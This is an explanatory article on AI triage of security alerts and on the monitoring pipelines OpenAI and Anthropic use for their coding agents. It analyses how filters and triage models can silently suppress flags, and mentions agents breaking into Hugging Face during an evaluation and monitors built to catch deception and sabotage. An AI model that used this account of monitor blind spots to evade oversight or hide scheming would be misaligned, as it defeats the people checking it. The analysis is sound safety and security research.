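# AI alert triage in security operations and safety monitoring, and how it can suppress warnings

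## What alert triage is and what counts as suppressing an alert

Alert triage is the initial decision about how urgent an automated warning is, which other warnings it belongs with, and whether to close it as harmless or pass it to someone who will investigate. Security teams triage signs of attack on computer networks, and AI developers triage warnings about their own models' behaviour. Both get more warnings than people can read, so AI systems now make many of these initial decisions, and the warnings they close are usually not checked again.

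### From a log entry to an analyst's screen

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, through an account that had no password. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the attack. Two minutes after the break-in, the attacker used the server to contact 250 outside machines within five seconds, looking for more victims. Zeek, a program that monitors the centre's network traffic, recorded those connections in a log, which is an automatic record of activity. A rule that looks for this kind of scanning matched the log. A rule or model that reads activity data is called a detector, and the record it produces, with a time, the addresses involved and a category, is called an alert.

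The centre's alerts flow into a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, a searchable store that gathers logs and alerts from many sources and shows them on a dashboard. The people who watch the dashboard, together with their tools, form the security operations centre, or SOC. At 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert, someone in the SOC recognised the attack and cut the server off. By then the attack had set off 1,101 alerts, and the day's total came to 17,839.

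Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensic work. The first tier is often the least experienced. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial SOC where the tier-1 analysts in the study were master's students on internships, with two weeks of training and about three months on the job. They escalated alerts that pointed to a successful attack, sending them to tier 2 with the evidence attached, and dismissed, or closed, all other alerts. A triage model is an AI system that makes or recommends the same choice.

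### True positives, false positives and benign triggers

In the Australian Signals Directorate's official guidance for security staff, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a true positive is an alert about an incident that is really happening, and a false positive is an alert when there is no such incident. Analysts find the term "false positive" too coarse. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners at seven SOCs, who separated false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from benign triggers, where the rule fires correctly but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine that needs it to run an old system.

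Benign triggers make triage hard because the alert alone seldom shows whether an attack took place. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test in which AI systems investigated alerts from replayed network records. A rule had fired on a successful login to a mail server. The surrounding records showed seven logins to the same account from one internal address in three minutes. The AI system first proposed that this was an attack, since the logins were too close together for a person typing. A second check found that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The alert was benign. That rule produced 433 of the 1,247 alerts in the test, and none of the 433 concerned an attack.

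Yang and colleagues studied 14.4 million network alerts that NCSA's tools raised between December 2020 and July 2022. They attributed 49% to benign triggers, 27% to failed attacks and 0.01% to successful attacks. They could not explain the remaining 24%, which they acknowledge may include successful attacks that the SOC missed.

What counts as a "real incident" also varies. The SOC in the study by Kersten and colleagues has a policy of dismissing failed attacks on internet-facing machines. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 alerts that triage was supposed to catch came from an attacker probing web servers. A SOC with the first policy might close many of those on purpose. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without checking what each study treats as an error.

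### Base rate, recall and miss rate

The base rate is the share of all alerts that concern a real incident. At NCSA, counting only successful attacks, it was about one in 13,000. Even that overstates how often real incidents occurred, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts counted came from the single database attack described above.

Two further terms describe how well triage copes:

miss rate = alerts about real incidents that triage closes ÷ all alerts about real incidents

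recall = 1 − miss rate

The miss rate of triage, also known as the false-negative rate, covers only incidents that the detector caught. The Australian Signals Directorate uses "false negative" differently, for an incident that raises no alert, which is a failure of the detector.

A low base rate distorts most other measures. If ten of 100,000 alerts are real, a triage model that misses one of the ten and wrongly escalates 1% of the harmless alerts will pass on nine real alerts and about 1,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of what analysts receive is then noise. The model closes about 99,000 alerts, and 99.999% of those closures are correct even though it missed a tenth of the real alerts. A model that closed every alert would be 99.99% correct. The miss rate is therefore the figure to ask for, not overall accuracy. Ndichu and colleagues put the tolerable miss rate in production systems at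 typically under 2%. Tsegai and colleagues tested designs with miss rates from 3.1% to 70.2%.

### Why nobody reads everything

There is no standard count of the alerts a SOC receives. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in security operations, cites reports ranging from a few hundred a day to well over ten thousand. A recent Ponemon Institute survey found that, on average, SOCs receive 4,330 alerts a day, have seven staff to handle them, and investigate 37% of them. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports these results and notes that Crogl, which sells an AI platform for this work, commissioned the survey.

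Vendors benefit if the alert load looks heavy, but even a much lower figure would justify triage. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, another vendor's survey, reports medians of about 100 alerts a day and about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. At those rates, investigating every alert thoroughly would take about 75 hours of work a day, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, and 18% of the SOCs surveyed have fewer than five full-time analysts. NCSA had far more alerts. Even after an automatic system had dealt with 45% of them, about 13,800 a day remained for a SOC of nine people. If all nine had done nothing else for eight hours, they would have had about 19 seconds per alert.

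### The same chain with an AI agent as the thing watched

Safety monitoring means checking an AI model's actions and reasoning for signs of dangerous or misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what its developers and users intend). It mainly covers language-model agents. A language model on its own produces text, and it becomes an agent when software lets it use tools. The model writes a request, such as a search or a command to run, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses that result to choose its next step, and this can go on for many steps without a person looking.

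Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a faulty program, and the agent starts searching the machine for passwords. The full record of the run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs, is called its trajectory. A second model, the monitor, reads the trajectory and raises a flag. A person or an automated system must then decide whether the flag needs human review. Benign triggers occur here too, since the repair may have required a password.

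| Stage | Security operations centre | Safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Networks, servers, user accounts | An AI agent at work |
| Record | Logs | Trajectory |
| Detector | Rule or model | Monitor |
| Warning | Alert | Flag, a kind of alert |
| First decision | Tier-1 analyst or triage model | Reviewer or triage model |
| People who act | Higher-tier analysts | The developer's safety and security staff |

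The parallel is limited because network attackers are normally outside the triage system, whereas the model a developer uses to triage alerts could be the same as the model being monitored, or closely related to it.

### What suppression is

Triage suppresses an alert when a detector has flagged a real incident, but the way triage handles the alert keeps the people who would act on the incident from learning of it. This happens most obviously when triage closes the alert, but also when it ranks the alert so low that nobody reaches it or adds it to a group that looks harmless. The definition doesn't depend on intent, because a software fault, an attacker's interference and a triage model acting on its own aims could all leave the same closed record. If triage escalates an alert and the recipient ignores it, that is not suppression in this sense, because the failure happened after triage.

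Practitioners use "suppress" more loosely, for any reduction in alert volume. Ndichu and colleagues describe filters that assign each alert to "pass" or "suppress", and most of what a good filter suppresses is noise. Zeek likewise merges many scanning alerts from one source into a single summary. This is routine, but the summaries can leave out targets. When Yang and colleagues recovered the missing details from the underlying connection logs, the number of machines known to have been targets rose from about 18,000 to 69,000.

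An alert can be closed without anyone finding it harmless. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI triage system with four labels for alerts that need no action: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, faulty data, and "undetermined". The last covers cases with insufficient evidence, so an alert can leave the queue because the system could not tell what it was.

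A suppression point is a stage that all alerts must pass and whose dismissals nobody routinely rechecks. A stage does not qualify if a second team sees the same alerts by another route or someone regularly reopens a sample of closed ones, because its mistakes can then still come to light. A tier-1 desk without such checks is a suppression point even when people staff it, since its analysts control what the higher tiers see. Replacing those analysts with a single model plausibly makes the problem worse. Kersten and colleagues found that analysts differ in how they investigate, so a colleague on the next shift may judge an alert differently from the analyst who would dismiss it, whereas a single model is likely to repeat its mistake on every similar alert.

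Suppression differs from two older ways of staying hidden, evasion and log deletion. In evasion, the activity never triggers the detector, so no alert exists. Four of the 11 successful attacks at NCSA between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from account owners or from other people and tools. The database attack also raised no alert at the time of the break-in, only once the scanning began. In log deletion, the intruder removes the evidence itself. The Australian Signals Directorate lists deleting or altering logs as a known tactic, observed in the Chinese state-sponsored campaign called Volt Typhoon, and recommends copying logs to a central store that the intruder cannot easily reach.

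Better detectors and safer log storage don't prevent suppression, because the detector has already worked and the logs are intact. The alert is still in the SIEM, and anyone who opened it could see what it was about, but it is marked harmless, so nobody has a reason to open it.

### Why wrong closures stay hidden

A SOC is more likely to notice when triage wrongly escalates an alert than when it wrongly closes one. A person looks into the escalated alert, finds nothing and closes it, which takes time but shows the SOC that triage made a mistake. When triage wrongly closes an alert, no ticket opens, and the record looks exactly like the thousands of correct closures around it. The SOC may find out only when damage appears or an outsider gets in touch.

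Ndichu and colleagues draw a familiar contrast between the analyst time that a needless escalation takes and the "unbounded organizational damage" of a missed attack, and conclude that filters should be very conservative. "Unbounded" is too strong, and needless escalations do more harm than the contrast suggests. Escalating everything would not solve the problem, because a team worn down by false positives starts to overlook real threats.

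A SOC can still catch an attack after wrongly closing an alert, because most intruders do more than one noticeable thing. The database attack at NCSA raised 1,101 alerts. But 1,069 of them were of one type, so a triage model that misjudged that type would have wrongly closed nearly all of them. Another of the centre's cases, an insider using its computers to mine cryptocurrency, raised only one alert.

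A SOC can work out from its daily work what share of escalations were needless, but not its miss rate, because that requires knowing the truth about alerts nobody examined. The pressure to adjust the system therefore comes mostly from needless escalations, which people can see, and it favours closing more alerts. Some SOCs add to this pressure by judging analysts on how many tickets they close, as Alahmadi and colleagues note. Developers also commonly train triage models on analysts' past decisions, so a real attack that an analyst dismissed may enter the training data as an example of harmless activity.

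Measuring the miss rate requires alerts whose correct answer is already known. Kersten and colleagues wanted to watch analysts deal with attacks, but real attacks were too rare to wait for. They therefore replayed the traffic of ten attacks into the SOC's sensors, which produced 22 attack alerts, and mixed these with 178 ordinary ones. Test alerts of this kind are called seeded alerts.

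## How AI ranks, groups and closes alerts in a security operations centre

An alert usually passes through several programs on its way from the detector to an analyst. Ordinary software collects the alert, merges it with its duplicates and looks up the machine and user involved. A language model used for triage then reads the result, sometimes searches for more evidence, and gives a verdict.

### From intake to verdict

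| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Alerts from many detectors, in different formats | Records in one common format |
| Removal of duplicates | The common-format records | One record per repeated event, with a count |
| Enrichment | The merged record | The same record plus facts about the user, the machine, the rule and earlier alerts |
| Investigation by search | The enriched record | Results of further searches in the logs |
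| Verdict | The record and the search results | A label, often with a confidence score and written reasons |
| Closure or escalation | The verdict | A closed alert, or an open one in an analyst's queue |

The order varies between products, and some skip the investigation.

Merging duplicates can greatly reduce the number of alerts. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model built for security data, includes a triage test with 1,588,769 alerts. Merging those that shared a machine, a detection signature and a five-minute window left 47,064 records, an average of about 34 alerts per record.

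Elastic, which sells a SIEM platform, says its own SOC uses fixed queries to enrich alerts before any model reads them. The queries fetch the written guide for the rule that fired, details of the user's job, and the outcomes of cases on the same rule that analysts closed in the past 30 days. The job details include whether the person joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90. Fixed queries are faster and cheaper than having a model search for the same information. Elastic also uses plain queries to close false positives its analysts already understand, and keeps the language model for ambiguous alerts.

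Lookups can fail, so designers have to decide how the system handles an alert when a fact is missing. CORTEX, the research system by Wei and colleagues, has a separate written policy for each kind of alert. If it finds no directory record for a newly created account, it cannot determine whether the account has administrator rights, and the policy treats the alert as needing no action. But if someone adds a login method to an account and CORTEX cannot establish the account's age, the policy for that kind of alert sends it to an analyst.

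In one of CORTEX's worked examples, an account logged in from London at 10:15 and from New York at 10:45. One agent matched the alert to the workflow for impossible travel. Another searched the account's recent logins and confirmed the places and times. A third concluded that nobody could travel about 5,500 km in half an hour, and escalated the alert. That agent's instructions also cover innocent explanations such as a VPN, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else.

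Elastic's *Alert analysis workflow*, the official documentation for the company's triage product, describes a model that labels each alert a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive. The software attaches this label to the alert with a confidence score and a rationale. An analyst who reopens a closed alert can check the rationale, but it covers only the evidence the model had.

### Ranking: open but unread

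Ranking sorts the queue without closing any alerts. Five analysts working one eight-hour shift a day can review 53 alerts if they spend 45 minutes on each and do nothing else. The alert in 54th place stays open in the SIEM and is ranked against the next day's alerts. If higher-scoring alerts keep arriving, nobody ever reads it. On a quiet Sunday, the same score might have been high enough for an analyst to review it. Microsoft sells triage agents of this kind in Purview, its data-protection product, and promotes them as a way to focus on the riskiest alerts in the queue.

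Rankers that all appear to perform well can put almost entirely different alerts at the top. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) compared three rankers on 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled in a working SOC. The first had learned from rewards which alerts to escalate. The second, an isolation forest, scored alerts by how easily they separate from the rest. The third was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce harmless alerts and gives a high score to any alert it reproduces badly. Because many alerts had identical features, Ghifiardi and Rachman compared the rankers on 503 clusters of similar alerts.

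Harmless alerts made up at most 4.1% of each ranker's top 32 clusters, but the isolation forest and the autoencoder had no top clusters in common. The reward-trained ranker shared about five with the autoencoder and, on average, fewer than one with the isolation forest. Ghifiardi and Rachman take this as a reason to combine rankers. In a SOC that runs only one, the choice of ranker largely determines which real attacks analysts read about first.

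Half the alerts in the study's data were real, which is unusual, so no short queue could have held all the real ones. About 96% of the 10,487 alerts that the isolation forest ranked highest were real, but about 27,000 of the test set's 37,205 real alerts ranked below them. The study's main measure, the share of reviewed alerts that turn out to be harmless, does not include those 27,000.

A ranker can also do worse than chance. In the triage test in *CT0*, the model could pass on about a quarter of the records each hour. It kept 6.0% of the 1,621 records labelled as part of an attack, where random picking would have kept about 25%. A simple priority rule based on alert counts kept 42.4%. The model saw only signatures and rough counts, which came to 181 distinct descriptions for the whole test. *CT0* treats the result as evidence against ranking from so little information, and the result supports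 no wider conclusion.

### Grouping: one verdict for many alerts

Grouping merges related alerts into one case, or incident. This often helps an analyst see an attack. A login from a new country, a new mail-forwarding rule and a large download may each look harmless, but together they suggest a stolen account. Grouping is also risky because each case gets a single verdict, which applies to every alert in it.

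Warnings can be lost as early as the training data. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that links alerts into an incident when they share evidence such as a file or an internet address. When analysts' grades within an incident disagree, the incident takes the majority grade, and a tie counts as a real attack. An incident with one alert graded real and two graded false positive therefore enters the training data as a false positive.

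AI triage also has trouble with alerts that join a case late. In Elastic's own SOC, the AI agents run again when a new alert joins a case, and they replace their summary if the verdict changes or important evidence turns up. They stop once an analyst takes the case, so the analyst has to notice any later alerts without their help. Microsoft's system also reconsiders its recommendations as incidents grow, but changes them for only 2% of incidents. Freitas and Gharib say this is because most incidents are short and contain few alerts.

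Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, a company article on version 9.5 of its security product, recommends closing false positives before grouping the remaining alerts. The triage workflow closes alerts it confidently classifies as false positives, and a feature called Attack Discovery then assembles the rest into attack chains. This order saves computation, but an alert that looks harmless by itself may be closed before Attack Discovery can connect it to others. Attack Discovery also searches the raw logs, so it may still find the same activity there.

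Analysts then work on the assembled findings. Elastic's *Triage Attack Discovery findings* advises them to create cases for confirmed threats and acknowledge low-confidence findings. Acknowledging a finding in effect sets aside a whole bundle of alerts in one step.

### Closing, and how sure a system should be

Closing an alert changes its status and usually stores a reason. Because a closed alert may get no further review, Tsegai and colleagues instructed the model making the final decision in their test to apply a stricter standard to closing than to escalating. The instructions allowed it to close an alert only if the evidence explained the activity as harmless or the alert's own content showed no sign of an attack. A search that found no other threats was not enough reason to close the alert.

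*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes triage as cost-sensitive, and decision theory turns the unequal costs of the two errors into a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, L the loss from missing the attack, and R the cost of a review. Closing the alert has an expected loss of p × L, and reviewing it costs R. If a review reliably catches the attack, the SOC should escalate when

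p × L > R, which is the same as p > R ÷ L.

If a review costs $30 (45 minutes of an analyst's time at $40 an hour) and a missed attack costs $500,000, the threshold is 30 ÷ 500,000 = 0.00006, or about one in 16,700. A SOC that followed this rule would close very few alerts without review. At NCSA, where one alert in 13,000 indicated a successful attack, the average alert would qualify for review on that base rate alone. Reviewing the roughly 13,800 alerts left each day after automatic handling would cost about $414,000.

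The rule somewhat overestimates the workload, because many attacks trigger several alerts, and missing one alert incurs the full L only if the others also go unread. Correcting for this would still leave far more work than nine people can do.

In practice, review capacity sets the cut-off. A team that can read only k alerts does best to read those with the highest expected loss, p × L, where p is the chance that the alert is real and L is the loss if it is. The cost of reading one more alert is the expected loss on the alert it displaces, which may be far more than $30. Sorting by p alone can give a different order. A 0.1% chance of an intruder on a server where a breach would cost $500,000 has an expected loss of $500. A 20% chance on a spare laptop where the damage would be $1,000 has an expected loss of $200. The server should come first, but a model that outputs only its confidence that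 an alert is real ranks the laptop first.

The same arithmetic applies to automatic closing. By default, Elastic's workflow can close false positives with a confidence score from 0.85 to 1. If the score were an accurate probability, an alert scored 0.85 would have a 15% chance of not being a false positive. If that were entirely the chance of a real attack, closing the alert instead of paying $30 for a review would make sense only where a miss costs less than $200. But language models' confidence scores may not be accurate probabilities, so a SOC would have to compare them with its own results before relying on either figure.

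### Classifier, single agent, several agents

Microsoft's guided response, launched in April 2024, shows how a trained classifier triages incidents on a large scale, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Each week the system trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined, on incidents that customers' analysts have graded as true positives, false positives or benign positives (another name for benign triggers). It describes each incident by the detectors, products and organisation involved, the category and severity of the alerts, and 67 numerical features, then compresses all this to about 40 numbers. It grades new incidents every 15 minutes and shows analysts a recommendation only when its confidence is high enough to meet a 90% precision threshold, which happens for 41% of incidents.

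In a test on 9,160 incidents from one region, the model graded 220 of the 1,149 true positives (19%) as something else. Freitas and Gharib call this error rare and put it at 2.4%, but their figure is a share of all incidents, including the harmless ones. The 19% may overstate the deployed product's error rate, because the test included uncertain incidents on which the product would make no recommendation. Some of the errors may also be disagreements about labels, since 170 of the 220 went into the benign-positive category, which SOCs define inconsistently. Microsoft also released GUIDE, a public dataset of one million incidents from 6,100 organisations with their analysts' grades, which outside researchers can use to train and test classifiers.

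A single language-model agent can work without such a history. It reads the alert as text, chooses searches, reads the results and writes a verdict. CORTEX divides this work among several agents. One manages the run, one selects from prepared workflows, others carry out the searches for each workflow, and one weighs the evidence and writes the report. If any workflow indicates escalation, CORTEX escalates the alert.

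Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for the security vendor Fluency Security, compared the designs using a dataset of several thousand investigations from working SOCs.

| Design | F1 on alerts needing action | False-positive rate | Median time per alert | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no search tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 28 s | 2,100 |
| One agent with search tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 44.6 s | 4,152 |
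| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 152.4 s | 23,600 |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of escalated alerts that were real) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. CORTEX did best on both quality measures but took more than three times as long as the single agent with tools.

Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but report no figure for it, so their results don't show how many real incidents CORTEX closed. With perfect precision, F1 equals 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall), so an F1 of 0.78 requires a recall of at least 64%. The miss rate could therefore be anything from zero to 36%. The false-positive rate is also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues compute it "on non-actionable predictions", which, taken literally, would make it the share of closures that were wrong rather than the share of harmless alerts escalated.

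It is also hard to tell how much the division of labour contributed, because CORTEX's workflows contain specific decision rules, while the single agents got general instructions and a few worked examples for each workflow. A single agent with the same rules might have closed part of the gap. Such rules also fix in advance what the system can treat as serious. In another worked example, someone invites a guest user into a company's finance group. CORTEX finds that the guest has no administrator rights and decides that no action is needed, but the workflow has no step for checking what members of the finance group can open.

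Elastic uses three agents in its own SOC. One looks for patterns in past cases, one investigates, and one writes the summary. Elastic reports that this design used far fewer tokens than one agent with many skills, whereas CORTEX used more than five times as many as the single-agent system it was compared with. The results may differ because Elastic uses fixed queries to fetch much of the context in advance and gives search tools to only one agent.

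### Learning from analysts' past verdicts

A triage model of any design can use analysts' past decisions. Microsoft's classifier retrains on analysts' grades. AACT, an earlier system that Wei and colleagues describe, imitates analysts' actions and closes alerts it classifies as benign. Elastic's agents have access to records of how analysts closed recent cases on the same rule. If 48 of a rule's 50 alerts were false positives, that history is useful, but it gives little indication of whether the 51st is real.

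*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) turns analysts' past decisions into written rules. For each type of alert, a language model reads 100 past alerts, along with the analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate them, and writes triage instructions. It tests the instructions on the same alerts and revises them based on the mistakes. The system accepts only versions that escalate every alert the analysts escalated, and picks the most accurate of these, which in practice is the one that closes the most harmless alerts. If no version qualifies, people continue to triage that type of alert.

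Chen and colleagues then tested the instructions on later alerts from a large company's SOC, using 150 alerts of each of four types. For three types, the system still escalated everything the analysts had escalated, though for one of these that meant only five alerts. For the fourth type, which concerned programs running on the company's machines, recall fell to 0.807. Analysts had escalated 60 of these alerts, and the system dismissed about 12 of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect results on past alerts did not guarantee the same on later ones. Their design therefore includes regular checks on a sample of the alerts the system has closed. If a check finds even one missed threat, the system relearns its rules from recent decisions.

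All these methods treat the analyst's decision as the right answer. Chen and colleagues state that their labels reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk. A recall of 1.0 in their study means that the system escalated everything the analysts escalated. If the analysts dismissed a real attack, the system's dismissal of it also counts as correct. Elastic goes further and instructs its pattern-finding agent to regard the analyst's closure reason as "the truth".

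A mistake can then reinforce itself even if nobody enters false verdicts on purpose. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes an alert. When a similar one arrives, the earlier closure leads the model to recommend closing this one too. A busy analyst agrees, and the history now contains two closures that seem to confirm each other. Elastic reports 92% agreement between its AI and its analysts, but agreeing is the easiest option in its SOC because one click fills in the notes and closes the case.

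It may also be unclear from the data where a verdict came from. Ghifiardi and Rachman found that the SIEM's category for an alert predicted the analyst's verdict almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that past verdicts may have shaped the SIEM's categories, and recommend an audit before anyone deploys such a system. Freitas and Gharib report a different bias, which arises because analysts grade only some kinds of incident and the model learns only from those.

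### Products that advise and products that close

An advisory system, often called a copilot, recommends a verdict, and a person closes the alert. Other systems close alerts themselves. In practice the difference is smaller, because an analyst who approves dozens of recommendations an hour with one click may barely check them, though each alert has at least appeared on the analyst's screen.

Microsoft's 2024 system only gave recommendations. Freitas and Gharib thought full automation was often impractical at the time, because a wrong response could disable important machines. Closing an alert carries no such visible risk, which may help explain why vendors have been willing to automate it. Microsoft's current documentation describes a Security Alert Triage Agent that resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies an alert as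 malicious. The agent is generally available for emails that users report as suspicious. A version for some cloud and identity alerts, including alerts about possible log tampering and stolen accounts, is in preview. The agent records an explanation for every classification. Analysts can correct any classification, but they can use corrections to teach the agent only for email and collaboration alerts.

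AI can close a large number of alerts. Microsoft claims that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails users report are false positives, and that its agent resolves these automatically. For a separate one of its managed services, Microsoft claims that AI classification removed half the noise from the analysts' queue "with 100% accuracy". Confirming that accuracy would require checking the incidents the system filtered out.

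Elastic's product can also close alerts automatically. Its documentation lists this setting as on by default, but Elastic's article on version 9.5 describes it as off until the customer turns it on. Either way, the workflow runs automatically only on alerts from detection rules that someone has attached it to. In the article, Elastic recommends starting with notes and tags, comparing them with analysts' own decisions, and allowing automatic closing only once the customer trusts the results. A customer who relied on the article and attached the workflow without checking the settings could accidentally skip that trial period.

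In Elastic's own SOC, AI closes 12% of cases without a person, according to Maggie Musquez, a senior security automation engineer at the company. Elastic wants to go further. Its head of security, Mike Nichols, told the technology news site SiliconANGLE that agents and analysts should together reduce the queue until only validated attacks remain, with people making the final calls (*Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC*, 2026). When agents remove alerts from the queue, though, people make those calls only on the alerts that the agents pass on.

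*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority has clear limits or whose behaviour others can audit. Commercial products offer some controls, such as Elastic's choice of rules and confidence range. But a confidence range only limits which alerts the system may close. It does not cap their number, so a model that becomes overconfident about a common type of alert can close every alert of that type while staying within its settings.

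## How AI developers triage alerts about their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents to write code and run commands on their own systems, and use other AI models to monitor those agents. An automatic rating or filter then screens the monitors' flags for importance, and a few people read what remains. At Anthropic in early 2026, the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts.

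### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it monitors nearly all of its internal coding-agent traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models. It reads the whole conversation, including everything the agent saw, its tool calls and its written reasoning. Suspicious conversations get a severity level, and the more serious ones go to people for review within 30 minutes. That is faster than the three and a half hours NCSA's staff needed to recognise the database attack, but the agent has already acted before the review. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster checks could eventually let OpenAI examine an action before the agent takes it.

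Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity and went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues its own hidden aims.

"Tens of millions" implies at least 20 million, so at most about one trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. There were roughly 46 of these alerts a week, few enough for people to read every one. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. The reported total doesn't separate these tests from real cases, so outsiders cannot work out the base rate of real cases.

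Much of the triage here depends on the severity rating, so a rating that is too low can suppress a real incident without anyone closing the alert. To judge how much depends on it, an outsider would need to know how many conversations were rated below moderate.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This is some evidence that the monitor doesn't miss obvious misbehaviour, but employees can report only what they notice. The comparison would not reveal an agent that sabotaged its work subtly enough to fool both its user and the monitor.

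In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI announced that it would extend the monitoring to training and evaluation runs. Comparing the monitor with employee reports will probably be less useful there, because these runs usually have no user to notice when something goes wrong.

### Anthropic's monitor and filter

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a pipeline with more steps. A supervisor model, which was Claude Opus 4.5 at the time, checked a sample of the code edits and commands that coding agents produced for most employees. For each check, it analysed the earlier actions in the trajectory as well as the latest one. It raised about 10,000 flags a week.

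A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removed flags that matched common kinds of false positive. A tool built on the same model summarised the remaining transcripts, then condensed the summaries. Finally, a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. The researcher worked in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

That is about one transcript read for every 500 flags. The share of flagged transcripts that were read may be higher, since one long run can produce several flags. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags the filter removed, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing happened there and how much in the summaries. This matters because discarded flags are not reviewed again, while the researcher may still notice a summarised one if the summary mentions the relevant part.

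Anthropic tested the supervisor on runs that were known to contain misbehaviour.

| Test material | Runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attack runs from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attack runs from scholars at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
| Real runs edited by hand to include sabotage | 5 | 100% |

The most realistic test was also the smallest, with only five cases. A monitor that catches just 55% of such cases would still catch all five about 5% of the time. Older, weaker models produced some of the test material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, generated the runs from the UK institute, so the perfect score on those runs is weak evidence that the monitor would catch attacks by a newer model.

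Anthropic did not test the filter, which is a more serious gap, because a real incident has to survive every step:

overall recall = supervisor's recall × share of real incidents the filter keeps × share of those that people notice

If the supervisor catches 91%, the filter keeps 80% of those and the researcher notices 80% of the remainder, the overall recall is about 58%. Only the 91% comes from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a similar limitation. Three days after publishing it in April, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

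Employees also see many commands before the agent runs them, but Anthropic considers this a weak check. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so people grow less careful about approving them, much as SOC analysts grow less careful with alerts after too many false positives.

### What the filter costs

By August, Anthropic had two monitors, each with a second-stage filter. Its second Risk Report puts manual review at "on the order of 50 trajectories per week", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's condensed version of the monitoring section in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same figure, which is close to OpenAI's roughly 46 moderate alerts a week.

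The monitors look for deception of the user, sabotage of the assigned task, actions that weaken security, and attempts to make an agent harder to observe. They also flag anything that could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic has listed. Mowshowitz would add a category for behaviour the monitor doesn't understand, arguing that unexplained behaviour is worth investigating even if it turns out not to be misalignment. The SOC system CORTEX takes the opposite approach to its "undetermined" alerts.

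The August report also contains test results for the second stage. Mowshowitz reads them as showing that the monitors did very well, but that the filters then discarded many correct flags, including most of them in two of the tests. The filters also cut false positives by a factor of about 185. At February's rate of 10,000 flags a week, nearly all of them presumably false, that reduction would leave about 54. This is close to the number of trajectories people read, but the match may be a coincidence because Anthropic had since changed its monitors and widened their coverage. Neither commentary gives the number of flags the new monitors raise.

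These losses matter more when they are predictable than when they are random. Suppose the filter discards 60% of correct flags. If each loss is independent of the others, the chance of missing all of five separate incidents is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so staff would probably learn that something was wrong. But if the filter consistently mistakes one kind of incident for a common false positive, it can discard every incident of that kind. Mowshowitz thinks random losses are probably tolerable but predictable ones are a real problem.

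Anthropic's wider safety case also depends on alert triage. Mowshowitz summarises one of its arguments as saying that a model that wanted to cause a catastrophe would have to think about it so often that the monitors would catch it at least once. This holds only if each of those thoughts has a reasonably independent chance of being detected. If the same filter discards all the resulting alerts for the same reason, repetition adds much less to the chance of detection.

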